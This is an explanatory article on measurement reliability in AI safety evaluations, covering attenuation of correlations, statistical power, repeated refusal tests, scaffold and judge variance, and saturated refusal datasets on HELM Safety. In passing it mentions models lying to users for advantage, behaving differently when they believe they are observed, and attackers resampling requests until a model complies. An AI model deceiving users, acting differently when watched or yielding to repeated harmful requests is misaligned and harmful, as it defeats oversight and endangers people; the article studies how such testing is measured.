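# Reliability of AI safety evaluation items and its effect on null findings

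## How measurement error can hide a real relation

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves where harm is possible, for instance whether it refuses to help with a poison or lies to a user when lying would be to its advantage. Each item in the test is a prompt, question or scenario, and a judge (a person or another language model) scores the model's response. The model's score is the average of its item results. Researchers use these scores to rank models and to study whether risky behaviour correlates with other factors, such as the model's size, general capability, training, or a trait it reports in a questionnaire.

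Studies that use AI safety evaluations often report null findings, meaning results in which no difference or association shows up. There may be no link to find, but a real link can also go undetected because the scores were too noisy or because almost every model passed almost every item. The two cases can look identical in a results table. Psychologists met this problem more than a century ago, when they began to correlate test scores, and developed the theory of reliability in response.

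Suppose researchers give 25 language models a questionnaire about a trait, such as willingness to take risks, and a set of scenarios in which the models can do harm. They correlate the two sets of scores and find r = .20, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. With 25 models, a correlation must reach about .40 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so they report that the trait does not predict harmful behaviour. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what correlation they would have seen if the trait did predict harmful behaviour.

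### True scores, error and reliability

Classical test theory splits an observed score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a model would reach if it took the test infinitely many times under the same conditions. Revelle and Condon, in *Reliability from α to ω*, point out that, despite its name, it is only an expected value, and that even a test that measures the wrong thing has true scores. Error is whatever makes the score on a single run differ from that average. For language models, Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* lists four main sources of error: the wording and format of the prompt, the randomness with which a model picks its words, disagreement between judges, and chance in which items were included in the test.

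Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of error)

Reliability describes a test's scores, not the models that take it. A group of models could behave very badly and still produce scores with a reliability of .95, as long as the test ranks them in nearly the same order each time.

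Because reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to total variance, it depends on which models take the test as much as on the items. In an invented example, the true scores in a pool of models have a variance of 6 and the error has a variance of 4, so reliability is 6/10, or .60. If researchers drop the oldest and weakest models and the variance of the true scores falls to 3, reliability falls to 3/7, or about .43, even though the items and the error variance are unchanged. Revelle and Condon give a human example of this effect. Scottish researchers gave people an ability test at age 11 and again 69 years later, and the scores correlated at .66. The less able children were less likely to take the second test, which narrowed the range of ability in the sample. Correcting for this raised the correlation to .73.

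### How researchers estimate it

Nobody observes a true score, so reliability has to come from how scores vary together. The most direct way is to give the same models the same test twice and correlate the results, which is test-retest reliability. With a language model one can simply run the items again with the randomness of its output switched on. Stanford AIMS Lab notes the price of this convenience, which is that one number absorbs everything that changed between the two occasions. (Estimating the sources separately, as variance components, takes a design that varies them on purpose.)

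The time between test and retest also affects the correlation. In one of the data sets that Revelle and Condon analyse, scores on ten items about anxious mood correlated at .85 when people answered them again straight away, but at .36 when they answered again two days later. The immediate retest measures how precisely the items capture a mood, and the later one measures how much of the mood lasts. A developer may change the model behind an online service without changing its name, so a retest after a month can likewise mix noise in the test with change in the model.

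Psychologists often prefer the intraclass correlation, or ICC, to the ordinary coefficient. In the form that suits two test sessions it is

ICC = variance between individuals ÷ (variance between individuals + error variance + variance between sessions)

If every model scores ten points higher the second time, an ordinary correlation between the two sessions does not change, because the models keep the same order and spacing. The intraclass correlation (ICC) falls because the shift adds between-session variance to its denominator. This makes the ICC stricter than necessary for a study that only ranks models, but appropriate for one that tests whether a model passes a fixed threshold.

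When a second run is not possible, researchers split the items of one run into halves and correlate the half-scores. Each half is shorter than the test, and shorter tests are noisier, so the half-score correlation is too low. The Spearman-Brown formula puts this right. For a test that becomes K times as long through the addition of comparable items,

new reliability = K × old reliability ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × old reliability)

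With K = 2, this formula turns a correlation of .43 between halves into a split-half reliability of .60 for the whole test. It also shows how reliability rises with test length. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of .80 would reach .89 with 100 items and .94 with 200. In the chapter's simulation, a single scored response has a reliability of only about .09, but by the formula a hundred such responses would have a combined reliability of about .91.

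Split-half reliability depends on how the items are split. Revelle and Condon computed it for all 126 ways of halving a ten-item anxiety scale and got values from .66 to .92, with an average of .87. A spread this wide suggests that the items do not all measure one thing. Cronbach's alpha, which most software prints by default, is a related estimate that also uses a single run. It underestimates reliability when some items reflect the trait more strongly than others, and it does not measure stability over time.

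### Spearman's formula

Measurement error can shrink a correlation, an effect called attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out this effect in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904), which introduced the formula now called the correction for attenuation.

Let x be a model's observed score on the trait and y its observed score on harmful behaviour, each the sum of a true score and an error. First, the covariance of x and y equals the covariance of the two true scores, provided that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, because then every term with an error in it averages out to zero. Second, a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and here the error does not average out: it makes both x and y more spread out than the true scores are. Third, by the definition of reliability, the standard deviation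 of the true scores is the observed standard deviation times the square root of the reliability. Putting these together gives

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Measurement error leaves the numerator of the correlation unchanged but increases the denominator, so the observed correlation is closer to zero than the true one. The old textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the same derivation and adds that increasing the number of observations does not by itself remove the difference. Testing more models therefore narrows the uncertainty around an estimate that is still too close to zero.

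Disattenuation rearranges the formula to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed correlation by the same square root. Spearman (1910) defended it against considerable opposition, arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well someone happened to measure the two things as on the things themselves.

### The 25 models again

Suppose, as a worked example, that the trait and the harmful behaviour truly correlate at .50 across models. By the standards of behavioural research that is a strong relation. Suppose also that the questionnaire has a reliability of .40 and the scenario test one of .60. Then

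observed r = .50 × √(.40 × .60) = .50 × .49 ≈ .245

So even if the true relation is strong, the researchers should expect a correlation of about .245, which is close to the .20 they found and well under the .40 they need for significance.

Power is the probability that a study detects a relation of a given size. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard formula for the sample that reaches 80% power at the 5% level:

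N = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ atanh(observed r))²

Here atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which stretches the scale of r so that its sampling error is roughly normal. With perfect measurement, the observed r would be .50 and the study would need 29 models. With an observed r of .245, it would need about 128. The researchers have 25. Solving the same formula for power gives about 22%, compared with 73% for error-free scores, so a study of this design would miss a real, strong relation about four times out of five.

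Even if the trait completely determined the behaviour, two measures with these reliabilities could not be expected to correlate above .49. This kind of limit is called a noise ceiling. With 25 models, the study reaches 80% power only at an observed correlation of about .53, its minimum detectable effect. It therefore cannot reach the conventional 80% power for a true relation of any size, and it would fail to detect a perfect one in about 29% of attempts.

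A researcher who leaves reliability out of the power calculation will therefore recruit too few models and be more likely to get a null result. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) report from informal talks with colleagues that psychologists do not routinely include reliability in their power calculations, and that published calculations hardly ever mention it.

Low power also distorts positive results. In the example, a correlation is significant only if it is .40 or more, at least 60% above the expected .245. If only significant results are published, every published correlation exceeds what the tests would typically show, even though measurement error shrinks correlations on average. Karvelis and Diaconescu describe both biases, and a reader who knows of only one will overestimate or underestimate the correlations in a small literature.

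Poor reliability also weakens comparisons between groups of models. Karvelis and Diaconescu show this, contradicting six papers they quote that treat it as a problem for correlations but as harmless, or much less harmful, for group differences. When group membership is certain (open-weight against closed models, say), the standardised difference between the groups shrinks by the square root of the score's reliability. At a reliability of .60, a true difference of .80 standard deviations shows up as .62, and the number of models needed for 80% power rises from 49 to about 82. Splitting a continuous measure at its median to compare "high" with "low" discards information, and their simulations show that this raises the required sample further, most of all when reliability is low.

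### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation rests on errors that have nothing to do with each other. In a study of language models that is a strong thing to assume, since one judge often scores both measures, from responses that the models gave in the same session under the same system prompt. If the errors correlate, the formula gains a second term:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y) + error r × √((1 − reliability of x) × (1 − reliability of y))

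If the reliabilities are again .40 and .60, but the true correlation is zero and the errors correlate at .50, the observed correlation is still .245. This value can therefore come from a strong true relation with independent errors or from correlated errors alone. Dividing by .49 to correct for unreliability would give .50 even in the second case, where the true correlation is zero. Negatively correlated errors can hide a positive relation that exists.

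A judge's consistent biases are harder to detect than its occasional mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab names preferences for longer answers and for text like the judge's own. Such a bias repeats on every run, so it becomes part of the true score in a retest, and reliability looks excellent. If a judge treats wordiness as a sign of the trait in one test and of harm in the other, wordy models will score high on both, with no error in the statistical sense. Agreement between two judges doesn't rule this out, because both may have the same bias. Scoring the two measures by different methods helps more, for example using fixed-choice answers for the trait and a record of what the model did for the behaviour.

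The reliabilities used in the correction are themselves estimates. If they are too low, the corrected correlation is too high, which is Revelle and Condon's main practical objection to using alpha for this purpose. They also mention psychometricians who reject correcting with classical reliability coefficients altogether. Borrowing a reliability from another study is riskier still, because it describes that study's pool of models. Someone who takes .43 from a pool of near-identical frontier models and applies it to a mixed pool where the reliability is .60 will overcorrect, with no sign of the error in the output.

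The calculation for 25 models treats them as 25 independent draws, but models from one developer share training data, training methods and often a common ancestor, so they tend to score similarly. In the extreme case, where five developers each contribute five near-identical models, the pool has effectively five observations, and a correlation has to reach about .88 to be significant. Real pools have an effective number of observations somewhere between 5 and 25. The dependence can also produce false positives. If one developer's five models happen to be both cautious in the questionnaire and harmless in the scenarios, a single coincidence is counted five times as evidence of a correlation. Some items may also favour one model family over others of equal ability, which makes scores within a family even more alike.

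The formula also describes linear relations between scores whose distributions are not too far from normal. Karvelis and Diaconescu caution that their equations become less precise when data are strongly non-normal or contain outliers. Harm scores are strongly non-normal because most models score at or near zero.

Even when all the assumptions hold, a corrected correlation is no substitute for a better study. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats an earlier review's cautions that corrected values are not suited to significance tests, are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones, and do not replace precise measurement. A sample of 25 models is too small to support the last point on the review's list, that the correction tells us whether a low correlation is due to error or to a real absence of relation. An observed correlation of .245 has a 95% confidence interval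 from about −.17 to .58. Dividing both ends by .49 gives −.34 to 1.19, which includes a moderate negative relation, no relation, a perfect positive relation and some impossible values. The correction multiplies the estimate and the width of the interval by the same factor, so it adds no information to the study.

### The reliability paradox

Hedge and colleagues tested whether seven classic tasks from experimental psychology, whose effects replicate across laboratories, are also reliable. Their three studies included 50, 62 and 42 students. Each student attended two 90-minute sessions, normally three weeks apart and at the same time of day, and did the same tasks in the same order, with several hundred trials per task in each session. The researchers measured retest reliability as the ICC between the sessions. The table gives the results for the main measures, with two values where two studies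 used the task.

| Task | What the participants did | Measure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker | Reported the direction of an arrow between distracting symbols | Slowing when the surrounding arrows conflict | .40, .57 |
| Stroop | Reported the colour in which a word appears | Slowing when the word names another colour | .60, .66 |
| Go/no-go | Pressed a key for three letters and held back for a fourth | Presses on the fourth letter | .76, .76 |
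| Stop-signal | Responded to a shape unless a tone sounded | Estimated time needed to stop | .36, .49 |
| Posner cueing | Watched for an X after an arrow hinted at its place | Gain in speed from a correct hint | .70 |
| SNARC | Judged digits as above or below five with either hand | Gain in speed when small numbers go with the left hand | .22 |
| Navon | Reported a large letter made of small ones, or the small ones | Extra errors on small letters when the large one conflicts | .82 |
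| Navon | As above | Advantage in speed for the large letter | 0 |

The value of .82 falls to .74 without one extreme participant. The average over the behavioural measures was about .45. An impulsivity questionnaire that the same students filled in had reliabilities from .70 to .91, so neither the students nor the three-week gap explains the low reliability of the behavioural measures. The students' performance also did not drift much between sessions, since most of the key measures were about as unreliable when the researchers compared halves of a single session.

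The last row shows a zero even though the speed advantage for large letters was highly robust and about equally big in both sessions. Practically everybody has this advantage to nearly the same degree, so researchers cannot use it to rank people. An experimenter who wants a dependable average effect needs participants who resemble one another, because differences between them go into the denominator of the t-test, but those same differences are the numerator of the ICC. Decades of selecting tasks for strong effects have therefore favoured tasks that separate individuals poorly, which is what Hedge and colleagues mean by the paradox.

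Subtracting one score from another can lower reliability further. In the first study, the raw reaction times in the flanker task had reliabilities of .74 (arrows agree) and .66 (arrows conflict), but the difference between them, the measure of interest, had a reliability of only .40. Fast people are fast in both conditions, so subtracting one time from the other removes the large, stable differences in speed between people but keeps the noise from both times. Safety researchers compute the same kind of score when they take harmful compliance under an attack prompt minus compliance without it, or behaviour when a model believes it is observed minus behaviour when it does not. An attack that works on nearly every model to a similar extent is an impressive demonstration but is poorly suited to measuring which models are more vulnerable.

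Hedge and colleagues also show how much reliability can affect a conclusion. Four of the tasks are supposed to draw on a common ability to control one's responses. In the pooled data from the first two studies (about 100 people), only 3 of the 15 correlations between six measures were significant, and two of those were between measures from the same task. After correction for unreliability (disattenuation), 11 of the 15 would have passed the same threshold. The correlation between go/no-go errors and stopping time rose from .52 to .90, and the correlation between Stroop and flanker slowing rose from .14 to .25. The researchers rightly do not present the corrected values as significance tests, because the threshold applies to uncorrected correlations. Several of the corrected correlations are also negative, which does not fit the idea of a single ability.

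### Modelling the noise instead of averaging over it

The psychologists Rouder and Haaf replied that the problem starts earlier, when researchers reduce a person's trials to one average. They drew random subsets of 20 to 400 trials per condition from the data of Hedge and colleagues and found that reliability rose steeply with the number of trials. A reliability of .60 for the Stroop task therefore applies only to a Stroop task of a particular length, and two laboratories that use different lengths are estimating different quantities.

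If the true effect varies between people with variance V, single trials vary with variance S, and each person completes L trials in each of two conditions, then the observed effects have variance V + 2S/L, of which only V is of interest. A hierarchical model describes single trials and people at the same time, so it estimates V and S separately and can estimate the correlation that one would see with unlimited trials.

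With one block of Stroop trials per session (fewer than 50 trials per condition), the ordinary retest correlation was .10, with a 95% interval from −.17 to .36. With all the trials it was .55, far outside that interval, so the single-block estimate was too low and its interval too narrow. The hierarchical model's estimate was .31 on the single block, with an interval from −.32 to .82, and .72 on the full data, which lies inside the single-block interval. Spearman's correction gave similar point estimates because it makes the same assumptions about noise, but the model also gives an interval that properly reflects the uncertainty.

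Rouder and Haaf then tested whether the Stroop and flanker effects are related after accounting for trial noise. Their model estimated the correlation at −.06, and a model comparison favoured no correlation over either a perfect or an intermediate one. The data suggest that the low correlation between the two tests reflects a real absence of relation, although the strength of the evidence varied with the starting assumptions of the analysis. Low reliability is a reason to doubt a null finding, but it is not evidence that a relation exists.

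The model cannot add precision that the data lack. Rouder and Haaf estimate that in tasks of this type people's true effects may range only from about 10 to 40 milliseconds, and that telling people apart may take several hundred trials per person and condition. Running that many trials could matter more than recruiting hundreds of people. Researchers who study language models also have reason to add items rather than subjects, because the number of models is limited but each can answer as many items as the budget allows. In the worked example, four times as many comparable items in both tests would raise the reliabilities from .40 and .60 to about .73 and .86. The expected correlation would rise from .245 to about .39, and the power of the study with 25 models from 22% to about 50%. Further items would add less and less power, because even error-free scores would give a study of 25 models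 only 73%.

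## Repeating the same refusal tests

A refusal test sends a model harmful requests and scores it by the share it refuses. Most benchmarks send each request once, but two studies have sent the same requests many times.

### How often the verdict changes

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections. The requests did not include the extra text that attackers add to get round a refusal. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how readily a model departs from its most probable next word, and the seed fixes the random draws. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows how many requests received more than one label.

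| Model | Responses that refused | Label changed, 5 runs at temperature 0 | Label changed, 5 runs at temperature 1 | Label changed, all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Five runs of the same request often produced different text, even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word and its output should not vary. Rounding differences on the graphics processors probably caused this. Llama gave the same text all five times for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. The judge also added some noise, giving mixed labels to identical responses for nine of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's text was the same all five times.

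Many of the changes are between refusal and partial compliance. The average share of requests with a changed verdict falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. In Larsen's exploratory breakdown by subject, 89% of 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm.

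Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, used fewer prompts and more repeats. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark organised by risk category. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. In a first pass with three responses at temperature 0, 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. With more repeats, failures appeared on prompts that had looked safe. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. Broadwater reports that models switched between refusing and complying on "a non-trivial subset" of prompts, but gives no percentage to compare with Larsen's.

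A percentage of this kind would be hard to compare anyway, because it rises with the number of repeats. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance (.95³) of showing no failure in three responses, and less than a 1% chance of showing none in 100. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing underestimates the failure rate. If responses are independent, as Broadwater assumes, shallow testing does underestimate the number of prompts with at least one failure. However, three responses per prompt still give an unbiased, though less precise, estimate of the average failure rate.

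### What the changes do to a score

A model's score on a refusal benchmark is an average over hundreds of requests, so the label changes seen in a quarter of them largely cancel out. Larsen compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label over all 20, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and they agreed 92.5% of the time. If 7.5% of responses depart from the majority, the variance between runs of a refused-or-not verdict is at most .075 × .925, or .069, for the average request. Over 876 requests, the standard error of the refusal rate is then at most √(.069 ÷ 876), or about 0.9 percentage points.

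Whether 0.9 points is a lot depends on how much the models in the pool differ. The four refusal rates in the table have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so if the other models are about as noisy as Llama, scores from two runs should correlate at about .98. Without Qwen 3 8B, which refuses far more than the rest, the standard deviation drops to 1.4 points and the expected correlation to about .72. Variances computed from three or four models are imprecise, but researchers who compare closely matched models should expect a correlation nearer .72.

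### Four sources of variance

Retesting with the same requests captures only part of the error in a score. A single verdict can vary for four reasons:

- **Model.** Some models refuse more than others across the whole range of harmful requests. This is the between-model variance that a study needs.
- **Item.** Nearly every model refuses some requests, while others get through to most models. If all models answer the same items, this variance moves all their scores together and cancels out of any comparison.
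- **Model-by-item.** A model can have a weakness for one particular request, beyond what its general tendency and the difficulty of the request would predict. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the parallel case of a model that has memorised one benchmark question.
- **Run.** The same model may treat the same request differently the next time.

Testing each model on each item several times separates model-by-item variance from run variance. With only one response per model and item, the two are indistinguishable, because either one appears as an unexpected verdict in a single cell of the data.

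Lee Cronbach, after whom Cronbach's alpha is named, and his colleagues set out the general method in 1972 under the name generalizability theory. It treats a test as a sample from a larger universe of items, occasions and judges that the researchers could equally well have used. A first study estimates how much variance each source contributes, and a projection then gives the reliability of any other design. If all models answer the same items, the reliability of their average scores is

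reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model-by-item) ÷ items + V(run) ÷ (items × runs)]

where V stands for variance. More items reduce both error terms, but more runs reduce only the last one.

Suppose the variances are .002 for models, .06 for model-by-item and .10 for runs. The models' true refusal rates then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.

| Items | Runs of each item | Calls per model | Reliability |
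|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | .56 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | .74 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | .77 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | .83 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | .93 |

Running 100 items ten times requires two and a half times as many responses from each model as running 400 items once, and gives a less reliable score. More repetitions of the 100 items can't raise reliability above .77, because each model's particular weaknesses on those items are the same in every run.

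A retest on the same items would not reveal this limit. Model-by-item variance recurs in each session, so a retest correlation counts it as a stable difference between models. With 100 items run once per session, the expected retest correlation is (.002 + .0006) ÷ (.002 + .0006 + .001), or .72, although the reliability is .56. With ten runs per session, the retest correlation reaches .96 and the reliability only .74. The retest correlation measures how consistently these 100 requests rank the models. Researchers testing whether a trait predicts harmful behaviour in general also need to know whether other requests of the same kind would produce the same ranking.

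The difference affects how one reads a null result. If a trait measured without error has a true correlation of .50 with the general tendency to refuse, the expected observed correlation is .37 with 100 items run once, .43 with the same items run ten times each, and .46 with 400 items run once. Researchers who observe .43 and correct for attenuation using a reliability of .96 get .44. They will believe they have removed the measurement error, although most of it remains.

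### Why repeats stop helping

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this kind of limit on a programming benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site that checks submitted programs automatically, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each, 15,840 runs in all. For one model, the variance of its score is

variance of the score = (variance between problems + variance between runs ÷ runs) ÷ problems

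Unlimited repeats would remove the variance between runs but not the variance between problems. The ratio of the variance with one run to the variance with unlimited runs is therefore the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance. Across the 14 models that Zhou and colleagues pooled, the median ratio was 1.34, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71. Since the width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Repetition had little to average out because a model's result was the same in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, on average.

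Repeats can help a comparison between models more than the median of 1.34 suggests. The variance between problems includes difficulty that all models share, which matters for predicting how one model would do on new problems but cancels when several models answer the same ones. In the worked example above, repeats can reduce the error variance by a factor of up to 2.7. The benchmark also ran at a temperature of 0.3, and a refusal test at temperature 1 with many borderline requests would have more run variance to remove. Even so, when Zhou and colleagues compared neighbouring models on the same resampled problems, which cancels the shared difficulty, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs after five runs.

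Repeats make more sense when new items are expensive. Under the study's cost formula, a second run is worthwhile once writing and checking a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model response, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Having an expert write and check a question about a dangerous biological procedure surely costs more than that. A pilot with two or three runs per item is also enough for a first estimate of the variances, which a single run can't provide.

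Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more at high temperatures, to get the right verdict on each individual prompt, which requires repeats. Repeats are also the right way to estimate what a persistent attacker can achieve. In 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs, at least one response complied, and for the median pair among these, an attacker could expect to succeed in two tries. For a correlation across models, which averages over individual verdicts, adding new items is usually better than repeating the same ones.

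### Wording, answer format and scaffold

Repeating a test averages out only the errors that vary between runs. If every run uses the same wording, answer format and surrounding software, the effects of those choices on a particular model recur each time and look like properties of the model. An effect that differs between models adds another error term to the formula, such as V(model-by-format) ÷ number of formats. A study that uses only one format does not reduce this term.

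David Gringras ran into this while studying something else. His LessWrong post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, explains that his starting point was a case in which government testing bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how each had extracted the answers and limited the length of the output. Gringras wanted to know whether safety scores stay the same when a model works inside a scaffold, the software that splits up tasks and passes text between several calls to a model.

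In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than the preregistered margin of 2 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, breaks a question into parts, gives these to separate "worker" calls and combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

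Tracing the text through the map-reduce scaffold showed that most workers never received the answer options of a multiple-choice question. These workers answered it as an open question, and the final step turned their answers into a choice. A follow-up experiment with five models compared multiple-choice and open-ended formats on the same items. Open-ended answers scored 19.6 points safer on sycophancy and 4.8 points safer on BBQ, the bias benchmark, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test used as a control. Gringras scored multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen option and open-ended answers with a judge model, so each gap reflects both the question format and the scoring method, not a change in how safe the model is.

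The sycophancy results show almost no effect on average, even though individual models changed substantially. Averaged over models, 33.8% of direct answers were free of sycophancy, compared with 34.5% of answers over all four set-ups. Under map-reduce, however, the share of sycophancy-free answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4, according to the LessWrong post. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 38 points to 2.4. Researchers who ran only one of these set-ups a hundred times would get a very stable ranking but would not learn how much the gap depends on the set-up.

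Gringras found that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. Scaffolds could still change how models rank, because the 0.5% describes average shifts, in which opposite movements such as those of Opus and Llama 4 cancel out. Gringras also estimated a generalizability coefficient, which measures the reliability of a single composite safety score built from these four benchmarks. The estimate was .251, but with only six models the 95% confidence interval runs from .000 to .879, so the data can hardly distinguish a useless composite from a very good one.

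The way this coefficient was first interpreted is relevant to null findings in general. The post reported it as .000, with an interval up to .752, and concluded that no composite score from these benchmarks achieves "non-zero measurement reliability". The interval didn't support that conclusion, because an estimate of zero from six models was still compatible with fairly high reliability. The revised paper says only that zero can't be ruled out.

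Wording alone often matters less than format. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the instructions. A fifth version did not ask for a letter answer, which led to long answers that were cut off. If Messing had counted those as wrong, differences between prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance in the overall result, compared with 2.7% without that version.

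Differences between scaffolds can also make capability rankings less certain. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials with six scaffolds and estimated that changing the scaffold shifts models' scores relative to one another with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When the intervals also include this variation and the variation from the choice of tasks, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

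### When one judge scores everything

A rerun normally keeps the same judge too. Messing had three judge models score 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under five versions of the judging instructions and with eight repeats. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5%, as did repeated calls. Compared with a single pass, using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many calls. Using all five versions with eight repeats would take 120 times as many calls and reduce the error by only a further 5%.

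A judge that is equally strict with every model lowers all their scores but doesn't change their ranking. Model-by-judge variance, which arises when a judge is harder on some models than on others, does damage correlations, and Messing's analysis doesn't separate it out. Larsen's data offer limited evidence of this variance for refusals, because two judges labelled the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They agreed on 89.1% of the labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku found refusals in 79.3% of Llama 8B's responses and 81.3% of Qwen's. Llama 3.1 70B found them in 83.1% of Llama 8B's responses, and subtracting these from its published total leaves about 91% for Qwen. Qwen's refusal rate is therefore 2 points higher than Llama 8B's with Claude as the judge and nearly 8 points higher with Llama 70B. More runs would make each rate more precise but wouldn't bring the two judges' results closer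 together.

More items would not help either. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out the consequence from the same kind of variance formula, with a term V(model-by-judge) ÷ judges in the denominator. The number of items doesn't appear in that term. With one judge and an unlimited supply of items, every other error term vanishes and reliability approaches

V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model-by-judge)]

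Suppose the model-by-judge variance is .001 in the worked example with variances of .002, .06 and .10. With one judge, reliability then cannot exceed .67, and the 400-item test has a reliability of .59 rather than the apparent .83.

Anand estimated the limit from 350,000 judgments of answers to three established benchmarks and one purpose-built set of questions. For each established benchmark, 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) answered the questions, and nine judges each scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The limit for a single judge was .600 on MT-Bench, .706 on AlpacaEval 2 and .792 on Arena-Hard. Anand included three of the judges, one of them a deliberately weak model, to test how much the choice of judge matters. With only the six current models as judges, a single judge is still limited, but the limits rise to .798, .829 and .918, so they depend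 on which judges one considers acceptable.

These benchmarks measure how good an answer is, so researchers shouldn't apply their values to refusal tests, where the judge's question is narrower. The finding that the question affects the ceiling does carry over. On MT-Bench, replacing Anand's general scale with the benchmark's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from .623 to .798 on matched material. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised it to .986 in a smaller experiment with 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so researchers who use this method need to run every comparison in both orders.

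Anand also describes a technical problem in retesting. The service that passed requests to the judges stored earlier responses, and at first it returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeated calls. As a result, the measured run variance was zero and the judges appeared perfectly consistent.

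## HELM Safety: datasets that almost every model passes

Extra items and judges make a score more precise, but they can't distinguish between models if the items don't elicit different behavior. On several widely used refusal datasets, nearly every model now passes nearly every item.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the HELM Safety leaderboard, which averages a model's scores on five datasets. BBQ contains multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 blunt requests for obviously harmful help, and AnthropicRedTeam contains prompts that people wrote to make a model misbehave. XSTest mixes harmless requests that sound dangerous with truly harmful ones, and HarmBench covers harms from cybercrime to chemical weapons. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) included SimpleSafetyTests only to give a rough "lower-bound"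 on harmful behaviour. They warned at the launch that the best models' scores pointed to potential saturation, or a ceiling effect.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited the version of the leaderboard that was current in June 2026, using 81 models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They wanted to know whether the refusal items measure a single tendency to decline harmful requests, which they call harmful refusal. They could not test this on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam or the harmful part of XSTest, because mean pass rates were between .92 and .94 and the items hardly separated the models. HarmBench had a pass rate of .67, so the rest of the audit concerns HarmBench. That rate is for plain requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends the requests directly, while the original benchmark wraps them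 in 16 kinds of attack.

### From two ratings to one pass

Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate each response on a five-point scale, and HELM rescales the average to a score from 0 to 1. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if it scored exactly 1. If one judge gives the top rating and the other rates the response one point lower, it scores .875 and fails.

The cut-off is already as strict as possible. A looser one could only turn failures into passes, so .92 to .94 are the lowest pass rates these ratings allow, and the cut-off did not create the ceiling. A looser cut-off would also raise HarmBench's .67, leaving less room for models to differ. Gringras found with BBQ that answer format can also shift a ceiling.

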